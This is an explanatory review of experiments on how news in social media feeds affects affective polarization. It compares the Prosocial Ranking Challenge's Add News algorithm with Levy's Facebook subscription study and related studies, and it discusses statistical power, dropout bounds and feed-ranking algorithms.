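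Two recent experiments are related to Add News, but neither repeats its test. Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2026), in *Frictions in News Consumption*, gave Facebook users an easy way to revise the list of news pages they follow. The users chose less slanted pages, and more reliable ones if they also saw reliability ratings, but the main outcome was which pages they chose. Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust*, asked people in France and Germany to follow news accounts on Instagram and WhatsApp for two weeks. In both studies, participants chose or agreed to follow the news, whereas Add News put news into people's feeds.

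To have a 90% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% level, a replication needs a standard error no larger than the effect divided by 3.24 (1.96 for the significance test plus 1.28 for the 90% chance). For an effect of 0.027 SD, the standard error must be at most 0.0083, about half the published figure for Add News. Halving a standard error takes roughly four times as much data, although a replication with two groups of equal size would need less because it would use the data more efficiently than the Challenge did.

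This table assumes two equal groups and the same dropout, noise and recruitment costs as in the Challenge:

| True effect | Participants who stay a week | People to screen | Recruitment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.044 SD | 6,000 | 160,000 | $260,000 |
| 0.027 SD | 16,000 | 430,000 | $680,000 |
| 0.020 SD | 29,000 | 780,000 | $1.2 million |

The sample size in the middle row is a sensible target. If the true effect were zero, an experiment of that size would usually rule out a reduction of 0.027 SD. But recruiting that many participants would be hard. The organisers originally expected to spend about $50,000 on participants for each algorithm, and Stray and colleagues write that their search for participants "essentially saturated the consumer market research industry for a few weeks".

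If 80% of participants answered a follow-up survey instead of 53%, about 10,500 participants would be enough. Stray and colleagues think confusion about payment made many people leave, and they would now explain payment more clearly and send monthly reminders. A platform could avoid most of these problems by changing the feeds of its own users, including on phones, and surveying a random sample of them. To learn whether the effect holds for Democrats and Republicans separately, it would need about 16,000 participants from each party.

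## What happens when people subscribe to news from the other side?

In early 2018, Levy offered American Facebook users subscriptions to news pages that leaned left or right. Two months later, people offered news from the other side were slightly less polarized than people offered news from their own side, but their opinions on political issues had not changed. Those offered news from the other side scored 0.028 SD lower on the polarization index than people who received no offer. The estimated reduction for Add News was larger, at 0.044 SD, but both estimates are too imprecise to show that the two methods differ.

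### One click at the end of a survey

Levy recruited participants with Facebook advertisements. About 980,000 people saw them, 88,000 clicked, and 37,494 ended up in the sample. Near the end of the first survey, Levy randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups. One group was invited to subscribe to four liberal outlets, another to four conservative outlets, and the control group received no invitation.

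To subscribe to an outlet, participants clicked Facebook's ordinary "Like Page" button once, and the outlet's posts could then appear in their feeds. Levy explained in the survey that subscribing could expose people to new perspectives, but did not pay anyone to subscribe. Participants could ignore the posts or unsubscribe at any time.

The liberal outlets were usually HuffPost, MSNBC, *The New York Times* and Slate. The conservative ones were usually Fox News, *National Review*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Times*. If someone already subscribed to one of these, Levy offered a substitute, such as *The Washington Post* or The Daily Caller. To study polarization, he regrouped the participants by whether the outlets they were offered matched their politics.

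Among people offered outlets from the other side, 48% subscribed to at least one, compared with 59% of those offered outlets from their own side. About 54% of liberals accepted a conservative outlet, while about 35% of conservatives accepted a liberal one.

People also preferred milder outlets. According to Levy's *Online Appendix*, 34% of participants who could choose *The Wall Street Journal* accepted it, compared with 13% for Fox News. The *Journal* was the least conservative of the four usual conservative outlets. Liberals in particular tended not to choose Fox News, so for many of them, news from the other side came from a business newspaper that leans moderately right.

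### What people saw and read

A browser extension recorded the feeds and news reading of 1,835 participants for at least two weeks. Those in the control group saw an average of 2,335 Facebook posts in two weeks, including 266 from leading news outlets. Only about three came from the four other-side outlets that Levy could have offered them. Offering participants those outlets added 31 posts, or about two a day, while offering own-side outlets added 64.

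Participants visited the websites of other-side outlets more often, an average of about 3 times in two weeks instead of 1.7. When a link from a newly added outlet appeared in their feed, they were as likely to click it as a link from any other news outlet in the same position. They did not compensate by reading less from similar outlets, so the overall slant of their news reading changed. The difference in slant between participants offered liberal outlets and those offered conservative outlets was 14% of the usual difference between what liberals and conservatives read. The effect weakened over the first six weeks but was still detectable after twelve.

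Most of the posts that people saw from the new outlets were about politics, but people were more selective about what they shared with friends. Levy searched the posts for political terms, such as politicians' names. These terms appeared in 68% of the posts that liberals shared from the liberal outlets they had accepted, but in only 41% of the posts that conservatives shared from liberal outlets. Conservatives who shared HuffPost stories often chose articles from sections such as parenting. Other shared posts came from moderate columnists or covered causes that both parties supported, such as a bill against sex trafficking.

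### Feelings changed, but opinions did not

About two months after the offer, 17,635 people answered a second survey, which included twenty questions about issues and political figures in the news, such as tariffs, gun control and the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. People offered conservative outlets were only 0.005 SD more conservative than those offered liberal ones, a difference well within chance. The data rule out an effect larger than 0.8% of the distance between the average liberal and the average conservative. Levy also found no evidence of a backlash, in which people move away from the views of the outlets they receive.

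Feelings toward the parties did change. These are the effects of an offer of other-side outlets, compared with an offer of own-side outlets:

| Measure | Everyone who received an offer (ITT) | People who subscribed because of it (TOT) |
|---|---|---|
| Polarization index | −0.03 SD | −0.06 SD |
| Thermometer gap | −0.58 degrees | −0.96 degrees |

The two columns show the same change. About 58% of the people who received an offer and answered the second survey had subscribed, so the effect on subscribers is a little under twice the effect on the whole group.

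The intention-to-treat effect on the index is −0.033 SD, with a standard error of 0.012, which would be unlikely to arise by chance. The thermometer result is weaker and is significant only at the 10% level. Answers changed most on the question of whether people found it difficult to see things from each party's point of view.

The change is small by either measure. In the American National Election Studies, the thermometer gap grew by 3.8 to 10.5 degrees from 1996 to 2016, depending on which respondents are included. An effect of 0.58 degrees equals one to three years of that growth.

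The improvement came from better attitudes toward the other party. Levy built a separate index for each party from the thermometer and three other questions. Compared with the control group, people offered other-side news scored 0.031 SD higher on attitude toward the opposing party (standard error 0.014). Their attitude toward their own party did not change. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, by contrast, about half of the pooled reduction seemed to come from people feeling less warmly toward their own side. A given reduction in the polarization index therefore matters more in Levy's experiment to anyone who worries mainly about hostility to opponents.

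### Compared with no offer at all

The two groups that received offers may differ because news from the other side made people less polarized, or because news from their own side made them more polarized. Comparing each group with the control group can separate these explanations. The effect was −0.028 SD for the other-side offer and +0.005 SD for the own-side offer, each with a standard error of 0.012. Nearly all of the difference therefore seems to come from the other side's news.

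This comparison is less reliable than the one between the two offers because about 49% of the control group answered the second survey, compared with 46% of each group that received an offer. Most of the difference arose because a few people saw the offer and then never finished the last page of the first survey.

As with Add News, the result could be misleading if mainly strong partisans dropped out, and there are some signs that they did. At the start of the experiment, the control group's thermometer gap was 0.4 degrees wider than the other-side group's in the full sample, but 1.1 degrees wider among the people who went on to answer the second survey. Levy adjusted for people's initial attitudes and characteristics, which halved the estimate from −0.055 to −0.028 SD. The adjustment can't correct for differences the first survey didn't measure.

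Lee bounds, a method that the economist David Lee devised, show how much damage such dropout could do. If 49% of the control group answered but only 46% would have done so after an offer, then about 3 in every 49 control answers, or 6%, have no counterpart in the other group. Nobody knows which 6% these are, so the method tries both extremes:

- Remove the most polarized 6% of the control group. The remaining control participants look less polarized, which makes the offer look as bad as possible. The estimated effect becomes +0.037 SD.
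- Remove the least polarized 6%. The control group looks more polarized, which makes the offer look as good as possible. The estimated effect becomes −0.064 SD.

Apart from ordinary sampling error, the effect should lie between these bounds as long as the offer didn't persuade anyone to stay who would otherwise have dropped out. Since the range includes zero, dropout alone could in principle explain the whole result. For that to be true, the missing people would have to be more polarized than the rest of the control group, but not the most polarized of all, because zero is a little under halfway from the original estimate to the upper bound.

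Levy therefore tried a less extreme method, leaving out the control participants who responded only after the last email or advertisement inviting them. This made the response rates nearly equal. The estimate stayed at −0.028 SD, and the bounds narrowed to between −0.041 and −0.016, which excludes zero. The method is valid if these late responders resemble the people who would have dropped out after an offer. Even then, the bound closer to zero is only about 1.3 standard errors away from it.

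The participants also leaned left and were more polarized than Americans overall. When Levy weighted them to resemble American adults, the effect of offering news from the other side, compared with offering nothing, shrank to −0.014 SD, with a standard error of 0.022. This estimate is too imprecise to show whether the offer would work in the general population. Levy's experiment is good evidence that news from the other side leaves people less hostile than news from their own side does, but weaker evidence that it reduces hostility compared with offering nothing.

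### Why subscribers saw so few posts from the other side

An offer of own-side outlets brought people about twice as many posts as an offer of other-side outlets. Levy worked out why by splitting the number of posts into three factors:

posts seen from the outlets = subscriptions × share of the feed per subscription × all posts seen

The averages over two weeks, for the 1,059 people in the two offer groups whose feeds he could observe, were:

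| | Other-side offer | Own-side offer |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions per person | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| Share of the feed per subscription | 0.97% | 1.43% |
| All posts seen | 2,043 | 2,292 |
| Posts from the outlets | 30 | 67 |

He then raised one factor at a time in the other-side group to the level of the own-side group. If Facebook had given each other-side subscription 1.43% of the feed instead of 0.97%, people would have seen about 14 more posts, or 40% of the gap. If they had accepted as many subscriptions as the own-side group, they would have seen 10 more posts, or 27% of the gap. If they had used Facebook as much, they would have seen about 4 more, or 10%. The remaining 23% arises because the factors multiply. For example, an extra subscription brings in more posts if each subscription also gets more space.

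Facebook's ranking was thus the largest single factor. Its algorithm relies partly on what each user has clicked and liked before, so a low ranking can reflect the user's own habits rather than an intent by Facebook to hide opposing views. People in the own-side group saw 106% more posts from their outlets in the first week than people in the other-side group saw from theirs, and 140% more in the second. This widening gap is consistent with the algorithm learning that people engaged less with the other side's news. The difference in Facebook use is uncertain, since it is significant only at the 10% level.

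These results help explain why a platform might add posts directly instead of suggesting subscriptions. Even if people accept a suggestion, the ranking algorithm can undo part of its effect. Add News did not depend on the user's consent to each outlet or on the platform's ranking. It could still be less effective if people responded by using the platform less.

### Is Add News more effective?

Stray and colleagues compare the 0.044 SD reduction from Add News with Levy's 0.03 SD, and the 1.5-degree reduction from all five of their algorithms with his 0.96 degrees. They suggest that this line of research "may be producing replicable results". All four figures point in the same direction, but the two in each pair are not estimates of the same thing.

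Levy's 0.03 SD is the difference between offers of other-side and own-side news. Add News had no own-side group, so Stray and colleagues compared it with an unchanged feed. The closest match in Levy's experiment is the comparison between the other-side offer and no offer:

| | Other-side subscriptions | Add News |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | No offer | Unchanged feed |
| Effect on everyone assigned | −0.028 SD | −0.044 SD |
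| 95% interval | −0.052 to −0.004 | −0.077 to −0.011 |
| Outlets | Clear slant toward the other side | Half moderate, a quarter left, a quarter right |
| Extra news | About 1% of posts | Up to 15% of posts |
| Time before the surveys | About two months | One to four weeks, then about three months |

The two effects differ by 0.016 SD, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.021, so it could easily be due to chance. The two indexes also use different questions, which could account for some of the difference.

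The comparison in degrees is more misleading, because 0.96 is the effect on people who subscribed, whereas 1.5 is the effect on everyone assigned to an algorithm. Levy's figure for everyone offered news from the other side is 0.58 degrees, but that is relative to people offered own-side news. He does not report the effect in degrees relative to no offer. If it is smaller by the same proportion as the index, it is about 0.58 × 0.028 ÷ 0.033 = 0.5 degrees. The reduction in the Challenge would then be about three times as large as Levy's, not one and a half times. But the Challenge's 95% interval runs from a three-degree fall to no change, so this does not show that its algorithms work better either.

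The effect on subscribers is a reasonable comparison for someone who wants to know what the news does to people who receive it. About half of the people in Levy's other-side group turned down the outlets, while Add News could insert posts into the feed of anyone who opened it on a computer. Dividing the group's reduction of 0.028 SD by the share who subscribed, about one half, gives a reduction of between 0.05 and 0.06 SD for subscribers, slightly more than for Add News. But a platform choosing between suggesting news pages and inserting posts should compare the effects on everyone, including people who refuse a suggestion.

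The amounts of news were also very different. The 31 extra posts in Levy's experiment were about 1.3% of a two-week feed. At its 15% ceiling, Add News would have inserted about 410 posts into a feed with 2,335 others, or 13 times as many. If a quarter of those came from the other side, a user would have seen about 100 of them, more than three times as many as in Levy's experiment.

The real difference was probably smaller. Add News changed feeds only on computers, where people spent a few minutes a day, and 15% was a maximum. Levy's subscriptions also changed feeds on phones, which his extension could not record. But people with the extension were more likely than other participants to accept an offer, so the average for his whole sample could be lower than 31. Without a count of the news posts people saw in each experiment, we can't tell which method had a larger effect per post.

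Levy also estimated what a larger change would do. In the control group, only about 17% of the partisan news in people's feeds came from the other side. He calculates that raising this share to 50% would narrow the thermometer gap by 3.9 degrees. This is a closer approximation of what a balanced supply of news might achieve than the effect of a few subscriptions. But the calculation relies on about 1,070 people, its underlying estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and it applies to people who were willing to subscribe.

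Levy also points out that he did not test moderate outlets. Half of the news available to Add News came from such outlets, so his experiment cannot show whether that half helped. The reduction from Add News might have come from its moderate news, from its other-side news, or from pushing other posts down the feed.

### What happens when people are paid to look

Other researchers have paid people to follow the other side, with conflicting results. For *Exposure to Opposing Views Can Increase Political Polarization* (2018), Bail and colleagues paid Twitter users to spend a month following an automated account that retweeted politicians, commentators and organisations from the opposing side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative account became slightly more liberal, but this change was not statistically significant.

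Bail and colleagues measured opinions about policy rather than dislike of the other party. Their result therefore contradicts Levy's finding that opinions did not move, but not his finding about dislike. An experiment could in principle push people's opinions further apart while making them friendlier toward the other party, although nothing in the Twitter study suggests that this happened.

Levy offers several reasons for the different results. Opposing politicians and commentators may annoy people more than opposing news outlets do. The Twitter users also had less freedom to avoid what they disliked, because the researchers asked them to turn off Twitter's ranking algorithm and checked every week that they were reading the tweets. In Levy's experiment, a conservative who disliked MSNBC could choose not to subscribe.

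A hypothetical example shows how this could produce opposite results with the same people and newspaper. Suppose half of a group would accept a free subscription, and reading the paper would narrow their thermometer gap by 2 degrees. The other half would refuse because the paper infuriates them, and reading it would widen their gap by 3 degrees.

- If a researcher offers the subscription, the first half reads the paper and the second half does not. The average gap narrows by 1 degree.
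- If a researcher pays everyone enough to read it, both halves react. The average gap widens by half a degree.

Levy's estimate for subscribers doesn't measure the effect on people who refused other-side outlets. Those who accepted were similar to those who refused. Their initial thermometer gap was 49 degrees, compared with 51 among the refusers, and they were only slightly more open to new ideas. But the survey did not measure how angry the refusers would have been if they had read the outlets anyway.

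Paying people to watch news from the other side does not always cause a backlash, however. In September 2020, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week. They report in *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* that the viewers learned about subjects CNN had covered, such as the coronavirus pandemic, took more moderate positions on some issues, and came to rate Donald Trump and other Republican politicians less favourably. Most of these changes faded after the payments ended and the viewers went back to Fox News.

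The CNN viewers received hours of reporting, often in place of the channel they usually watched, while the Twitter users received short messages from political opponents on top of everything else in their feeds. Either difference could explain why only the CNN viewers moderated their views. The CNN study also supports Levy's view that news outlets provoke less resistance than partisan voices, but both experiments paid people to take part and so missed anyone who would refuse at any price.

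Add News falls between offering people a subscription and paying them to read. Its users did not choose the outlets, so it also reached people who would have turned down a subscription. But nobody paid them to read the posts or tested them afterward, and they could scroll past headlines that annoyed them. Average polarization still fell, which suggests that any backlash was smaller than the improvement among everyone else, though it could still have been substantial for some users. A future experiment could check this by asking participants at the start which outlets they would accept, adding the same news to a random half of all feeds, and estimating the effect separately for those who said they would accept the outlets and those who said they would not.

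## Does news from one's own side increase hostility?

Partisans who get more news from their own side tend to dislike the other party more, but probably mostly because hostile people choose such news. Experimenters who gave people more news from their own side, or less from like-minded sources, found no clear change in hostility, although they could have missed very small effects. Adding reliable news from a user's own side is therefore unlikely to do much harm, though it may not help much.

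### The link in surveys

*Implications of pro- and Counterattitudinal Information Exposure for Affective Polarization* (Garrett, Gvirsman and colleagues, 2014) reports on surveys conducted in the United States and Israel right after national elections. In both countries, people who saw more news that supported their own side were more hostile to the other side. *From Selective Exposure to Mobilization* (Lee, 2025) found the same link in the 2020 American National Election Studies survey.

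People who follow their own side's news can be more hostile on average even if the news has no effect. Suppose 100 partisans have a thermometer gap of 60 degrees and another 100 have a gap of 20. In the more hostile group, 80 people follow their own side's news, compared with 20 in the milder group. The average gap is then 52 degrees among followers and 28 among everyone else, even though the news changed no one's feelings.

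Hostility seems to influence which news people trust. *How Affective Polarization Deepens the Partisan Divide in US Cable News Use* draws on two surveys of the same people and reports that more polarized partisans were more biased toward their own party's channels when judging credibility. Someone who trusts Fox News and distrusts MSNBC has a reason to watch only Fox.

A partial remedy is to compare people with themselves over time. Garrett, Long and Jeong did this in *From partisan media to misperception* with three surveys from the 2012 presidential campaign. They found evidence that exposure to conservative media widened the gap between people's feelings toward the two candidates. The method removes the influence of stable traits, such as a lifelong dislike of Democrats. But if a scandal makes a conservative angrier and also leads them to watch Fox News, the anger will still look like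 an effect of the news.

Surveys also rely on people remembering what they read. Wojcieszak and colleagues therefore combined questionnaires with participants' browsing histories, about 38 million website visits in total. They found no link between visits to partisan news sites and polarization, according to PsyPost's *Exposure to partisan news is not associated with polarization, study finds*. But the histories left out phones, television, radio and any headline that people saw in a feed without clicking. Such gaps make a measure noisy, which pulls an estimated link toward zero. The browsing data may therefore understate the effect of partisan news, while the surveys may overstate it.

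### How much of the link is causal?

Levy's subscription experiment can help separate the effect of news from the effect of choice, because random offers changed people's news regardless of how hostile they were. Levy calculated the share of partisan news posts in each person's feed that came from the other side. In the control group, whose news he had not influenced, people with a share one SD higher were 0.38 SD less polarized. This raw correlation includes the influence of people's own choices.

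To estimate the causal part, he used instrumental variables, a method that considers only the differences in news that the random offers produced. In its simplest form:

effect of the news mix = difference in polarization between the two offer groups ÷ difference in their other-side share

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people offered other-side outlets have an other-side share 20 percentage points higher than people offered own-side outlets, and polarization 0.10 SD lower. Each percentage point then reduces polarization by 0.10 / 20 = 0.005 SD. If the share has an SD of 26 points, a one-SD increase reduces polarization by 26 × 0.005 = 0.13 SD.

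Levy's actual estimate was also 0.13 SD. In his slides, he divides this by the raw correlation of 0.38 to get 34%. With a second measure, of how far the news in a feed leans toward the user's own side, the effect was 0.11 SD, or 26% of that measure's raw correlation. On these estimates, roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the link comes from differences between people who choose different news.

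The percentages are rough because both effects are significant only at the 10% level. For an estimate of 0.13 SD, that implies a 95% interval from about zero to 0.27 SD, so the causal part could be from nothing to about 70% of the correlation. The method also assumes that the offers affected people's feelings only by changing the news in their feeds.

These estimates also don't isolate the effect of own-side news, because the other-side share rises if a person sees either more posts from the other side or fewer from their own. A more direct test compares people offered own-side outlets with people offered nothing. The offer raised the number of posts people saw from those outlets in two weeks from about 23 to about 87, but polarization rose by only 0.005 SD, well within what chance could produce (95% interval −0.019 to 0.029).

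Levy also estimated how much Facebook's feed adds to any polarization caused by people's own news choices. In the control group, 17% of the partisan news in the feed came from the other side, compared with 19% of the partisan news people visited outside Facebook. Raising the feed's share to match would narrow the thermometer gap by only 0.24 degrees, or by 0.62 degrees on the second measure.

### A month of Fox News or HuffPost

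In *The consequences of online partisan media*, Guess, Barberá and colleagues (2021) tested partisan news on 1,037 members of a nationally representative online panel during the 2018 midterm campaign. They asked a third of participants to make Fox News their browser's homepage for a month and another third to use HuffPost, according to the University of Illinois' *Partisan media sites may not sway opinions, but erode trust* (2021). The remaining third changed nothing. Participants also had an incentive to change which accounts they followed on social media.

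Records of about 19 million web visits show that the changes in people's news reading lasted at least eight weeks. But the researchers found little evidence that either outlet changed people's opinions or their feelings toward the parties. In later surveys, people in both groups trusted the mainstream media less, and this loss was still visible up to a year later.

The experiment was too small to detect an effect as small as the one estimated for Add News. With about 345 people per group, a study can usually detect a difference of about 0.2 SD or more, or a little over 0.1 SD if it adjusts well for people's initial feelings, and even the lower figure is more than twice the Add News estimate. The researchers also assigned outlets without regard to party, so only some participants in each group received news from their own side. Guess and colleagues' result rules out a large effect of a partisan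 homepage, but it is compatible with an effect of 0.03 or 0.04 SD in either direction.

### Fewer posts from like-minded sources

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) took the opposite approach in a much larger experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. They worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, to change the feeds of about half of 23,377 American users from 24 September to 23 December 2020. In those feeds, Facebook moved down everything from friends, pages and groups that its software estimated to share the user's political leaning. The academic authors had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block the results.

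On a typical day, the average participant's feed contained:

| Source of posts | Normal feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 143 (53.7%) | 92 (36.2%) |
| Neither side | 68 (25.6%) | 92 (35.9%) |
| Other side | 55 (20.7%) | 71 (27.9%) |
| All posts | 267 | 255 |

Posts from neutral sources increased more than posts from the other side, and the feed became slightly shorter. Participants also engaged more often with the like-minded posts they still saw, which may have offset part of the change.

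Surveys after the election found no measurable effect on affective polarization or on seven other main measures of political attitudes. The estimate for affective polarization was within 0.03 SD of zero. It is less clear whether the experiment could have detected an effect as small as the 0.044 SD reduction from Add News. Nyhan and colleagues say they can confidently rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more, but they also give a minimum detectable effect of 0.019 SD for affective polarization. The smaller figure seems to describe the sample before they weighted it to represent Facebook's users, and weighting makes estimates noisier. If so, the experiment would probably have detected an effect the size of Add News's among its participants, but might have missed it after weighting.

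The experiment is good evidence that a moderate cut in like-minded content does little, but despite its size, it is weaker evidence about the effect of own-side news in particular. Facebook moved down personal posts from like-minded friends and relatives as well as partisan articles, and news made up only 6.7% of what the median American user saw. About 47% of that news came from like-minded sources. If participants had similar feeds, they normally saw about eight news posts a day from like-minded sources, and the experiment removed about three of them, though they saw slightly more news overall.

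### Is the effect zero or just too small to see?

Together, these experiments make it unlikely that a moderate change in own-side news shifts affective polarization by much more than 0.03 SD within a few months. All of them could easily have missed an effect of 0.01 or 0.02 SD.

An experiment can also fail because participants hardly notice the added news. In *Partisan Media Effects Beyond One-shot Experimental Designs*, Searles and colleagues added Fox News or MSNBC stories to the feed of an online news portal. Fox News supplied 707 stories in a week, but the average participant in that group saw fewer than four Fox headlines, and the group opened only about one story for every six participants. The average participant in the MSNBC group saw less than half a headline. The study measured how fair people thought the channels were, not hostility, but the same problem could hide an effect on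 hostility.

Another possibility is that own-side news had most of its effect years ago. Nyhan and colleagues report that the median American Facebook user already got 50.4% of their posts from like-minded sources and 14.7% from the other side. If the first few hundred partisan stories harden someone's feelings and the next few hundred add little, neither a moderate increase nor a moderate cut would have much effect. This could also explain why Levy found an effect only for news from the other side. His other-side offer increased the number of posts people saw from the offered outlets about twelvefold, while the own-side offer increased it less than fourfold.

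No experiment on existing users can measure what they have already absorbed. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that effects differed with age or years on Facebook, which is mild evidence against a slow build-up. They also warn that cutting like-minded content might reduce polarization less than adding it would increase it. They chose not to test an increase because they thought it might harm participants. Levy did test one, by offering people news from their own side, and found almost no effect, but the experiment lasted only two months.

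Longer exposure does not always produce larger effects, however. In *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy*, Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues (2025) encouraged people in Türkiye to follow a news outlet for seven months, usually one from the opposing political camp. Affective polarization had fallen after four months, but the reduction was gone by the end. People who received pro-government outlets also became more favourable to the ruling party, and this change was still present more than a year later. News can evidently change people's political opinions over many months without a lasting change in how they feel about the other camp. The experiment assigned only a few people to outlets from their own side, so it is better evidence about timing than about own-side news.

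Experiments that change one person's feed at a time may also miss effects that depend on other people. *Social media news use and polarized partisan perceptions* (2025) links getting news on social media to more political discussion. People who discuss politics more with like-minded people feel more strongly that the other side's outlets are hostile, and that feeling predicts affective polarization. If own-side news increases hostility partly because friends get angry about it together, changing the feeds of a few thousand people who don't know each other would miss that effect. The study is a survey, though, so the link may instead arise because hostile people talk about politics with each other more.

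Recent evidence from X also suggests that more news from followed accounts has little effect on affective polarization. Gauthier and colleagues switched users between X's chronological and algorithmic feeds, and Stray and colleagues note that affective polarization did not change. News organisations supplied more than twice as large a share of the chronological feed as of the algorithmic one, and since people choose whom to follow, much of the extra news probably came from their own side. The switch also changed many other things, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of that news.

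### Does the balance of added news matter?

Add News drew from a politically balanced pool, but a user's feelings depend on the news that reaches the feed. Levy estimated that each additional percentage point of other-side news, as a share of all partisan news in the feed, narrows the thermometer gap by about 0.12 degrees, which allows a rough calculation of how much the feed's balance might matter.

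Suppose someone's feed contains 100 partisan news posts, 83 from their own side and 17 from the other, which matches Levy's control group. An algorithm adds 120 news posts, half of them from moderate outlets and the other 60 from partisan ones:

| Added partisan posts | Other-side share afterward | Predicted change in thermometer gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30 own side, 30 other side | 29% | −1.5 degrees |
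| 50 own side, 10 other side | 17% | None |
| 54 own side, 6 other side | 14% | +0.3 degrees |
| 60 own side, 0 other side | 11% | +0.8 degrees |

The feed already leans so far toward the user's own side that even a heavy tilt in the added news hardly changes the mix. The main drawback of the tilt is that it loses the benefit of adding news. On these numbers, the added news reduces hostility only if more than about one partisan post in six comes from the other side.

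The calculation assumes that the mix of partisan news matters but not the amount, that moderate news has no effect, and that people who would turn down other-side outlets react like those who accept them. The 0.12-degree figure is also imprecise, but the calculation agrees with the result of Levy's own-side offer.

Matching news to the topics in a user's feed, as Add News did, could unintentionally favor news from the user's own side. If most posts in the feed come from like-minded people, the best match may often be an outlet that covers the same grievances. Ranking the added news by predicted engagement would probably increase this bias. In Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, people who saw more content from the other side engaged with a smaller fraction of it, and an engagement-based algorithm would respond by showing them less of it.

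Including news from the other side seems to carry little risk of a backlash on average. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* reports an experiment with 958 members of an American browsing panel, in which even extreme articles from the opposing side seldom moved people further from that side. The outlets in Add News had to pass reliability ratings, so their articles should usually provoke less anger than those extreme ones.

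Balancing a feed involves the topics of its stories as well as the slant of its outlets. In *Effects of Over-Time Exposure to Partisan Media and Coverage of Polarization*, Heseltine, von Hohenberg and colleagues (2025) treat stories about political division as a separate influence from partisan outlets, because centrist outlets publish such stories too. A feed with equal numbers of left- and right-leaning outlets could still fill up with articles about how much the two parties hate each other.

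Own-side news could also have harms that a feeling thermometer does not measure. Guess and colleagues found a loss of trust in the media with outlets they had chosen for their slant, and this may not occur with outlets chosen for reliability. In Princeton University's *Consuming online partisan news leads to distrust in the media* (2021), Guess suggests that platforms could use the same kind of default setting to promote authoritative, nonpartisan news. To keep its added news balanced, a platform could apply the quotas for left, moderate and right to the posts each user receives after personalization, rather than only to the pool.

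## Does adding news work as well as pushing hostile posts down?

In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, adding news reduced affective polarization by 0.044 standard deviations, and an algorithm that demoted toxic posts reduced it by 0.042. These estimates are too uncertain to show which method works better. Demotion has somewhat more evidence, because a separate experiment on X found that people felt warmer toward the other party when hostile posts were moved down their feeds. The two methods also overlap, since each added news post pushed other posts down.

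Stray and colleagues suggest that demoting some content may be an important part of reducing polarization, because the algorithm that did so had a significant effect and a similar one without demotion did not. But they also conclude from Add News that downranking "isn't strictly necessary" if a platform can insert good posts that would not normally appear.

### How the other four algorithms worked

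Uprank Bridging and Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic both used software that Google's Jigsaw had trained on people's ratings of online comments. Uprank Bridging sorted posts by the average of six scores: reasoning, personal stories, compassion, respect, curiosity and affinity, which means a sense of shared interests or outlook. The second algorithm subtracted two penalties from that average:

score = constructive average − ½ × divisive rhetoric − ½ × toxicity

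The divisive rhetoric score averages the scores for fearmongering, stereotyping and a third category that combines scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. The toxicity score averages the scores for general toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on people's identity.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone posts a moving story about a hospital bill and ends by calling the other party's voters heartless. The story has a constructive average of 0.50 and a polite question about roadworks has 0.40, so Uprank Bridging ranks the story first. If the story also scores 0.5 for divisive rhetoric and 0.4 for toxicity, the second algorithm gives it 0.50 − 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05. The question has no penalties, so it stays at 0.40 and ranks first.

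Both algorithms moved posts by an average of about 15 places in a batch of 50. Unlike the other three, they also reordered comments.

Challenging Stereotypes and Diverse Approval replaced political posts with other posts. For Challenging Stereotypes, a language model rated posts from several hundred accounts and forums. It looked for posts that went against political stereotypes, and for posts that a user would probably disagree with from a source they usually agreed with, or agree with from a source they usually disagreed with. The algorithm filtered out outrage bait, conspiracy theories and strongly partisan posts, then alternated between liberal and conservative ones. Its designers hoped to correct exaggerated beliefs about how extreme the other side is.

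For Diverse Approval, a language model estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how valuable and interesting an average Democrat and an average Republican would find each candidate post. The post's score was the lower of the two estimates and had to be at least 3, so a post with estimates of 5 and 2 failed. The designers did not systematically check these estimates against the opinions of real Democrats and Republicans.

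Both replacement algorithms also showed people news. Diverse Approval drew on news outlets with little slant, as well as politicians and nonprofit organisations. Its pool included 1,130 Facebook pages and 1,620 Twitter accounts, according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's midpoint update. Fox News, The Hill and Politico were among the Twitter accounts that supplied the most top-scoring posts for Challenging Stereotypes. Unlike these two algorithms, Add News required reliable outlets, matched posts to topics in the user's feed and kept all the platform's posts.

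These are the estimated effects on the polarization index, in standard deviations:

| Algorithm | Change to the feed | Effect | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add News | Inserts news | −0.044 | 0.017 | −0.077 to −0.011 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Moves constructive posts up and toxic ones down | −0.042 | 0.017 | −0.075 to −0.009 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with surprising ones | −0.020 | 0.019 | −0.057 to 0.017 |
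| Uprank Bridging | Moves constructive posts up | −0.015 | 0.019 | −0.052 to 0.022 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones both parties might value | −0.011 | 0.018 | −0.046 to 0.024 |

None of the other four algorithms had a detectable effect on empathy, well-being, support for violence or news knowledge. The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic algorithm appeared to increase trust in other people by 0.097 SD (standard error 0.041), if the researchers read the trust scale in the right direction. Challenging Stereotypes may have made its users slightly more likely to believe that the other party supports violence, the opposite of what was intended. That increase was 0.072 SD and is significant only at the 10% level.

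### Why the results don't give a ranking

Only the top two effects in the table are statistically significant, but the other three algorithms may work just as well. Two equally effective algorithms can easily produce one significant result and one insignificant one, so ranking the algorithms requires comparing them with each other.

The standard error of the difference between any two arms is about 0.02 SD. "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" differ by 0.002 SD, but with that standard error, either could be better by as much as 0.04 SD. The largest difference, between "Add News" and "Diverse Approval", is 0.033 SD, or about 1.6 standard errors, which isn't significant even before correcting for having picked the largest of ten differences.

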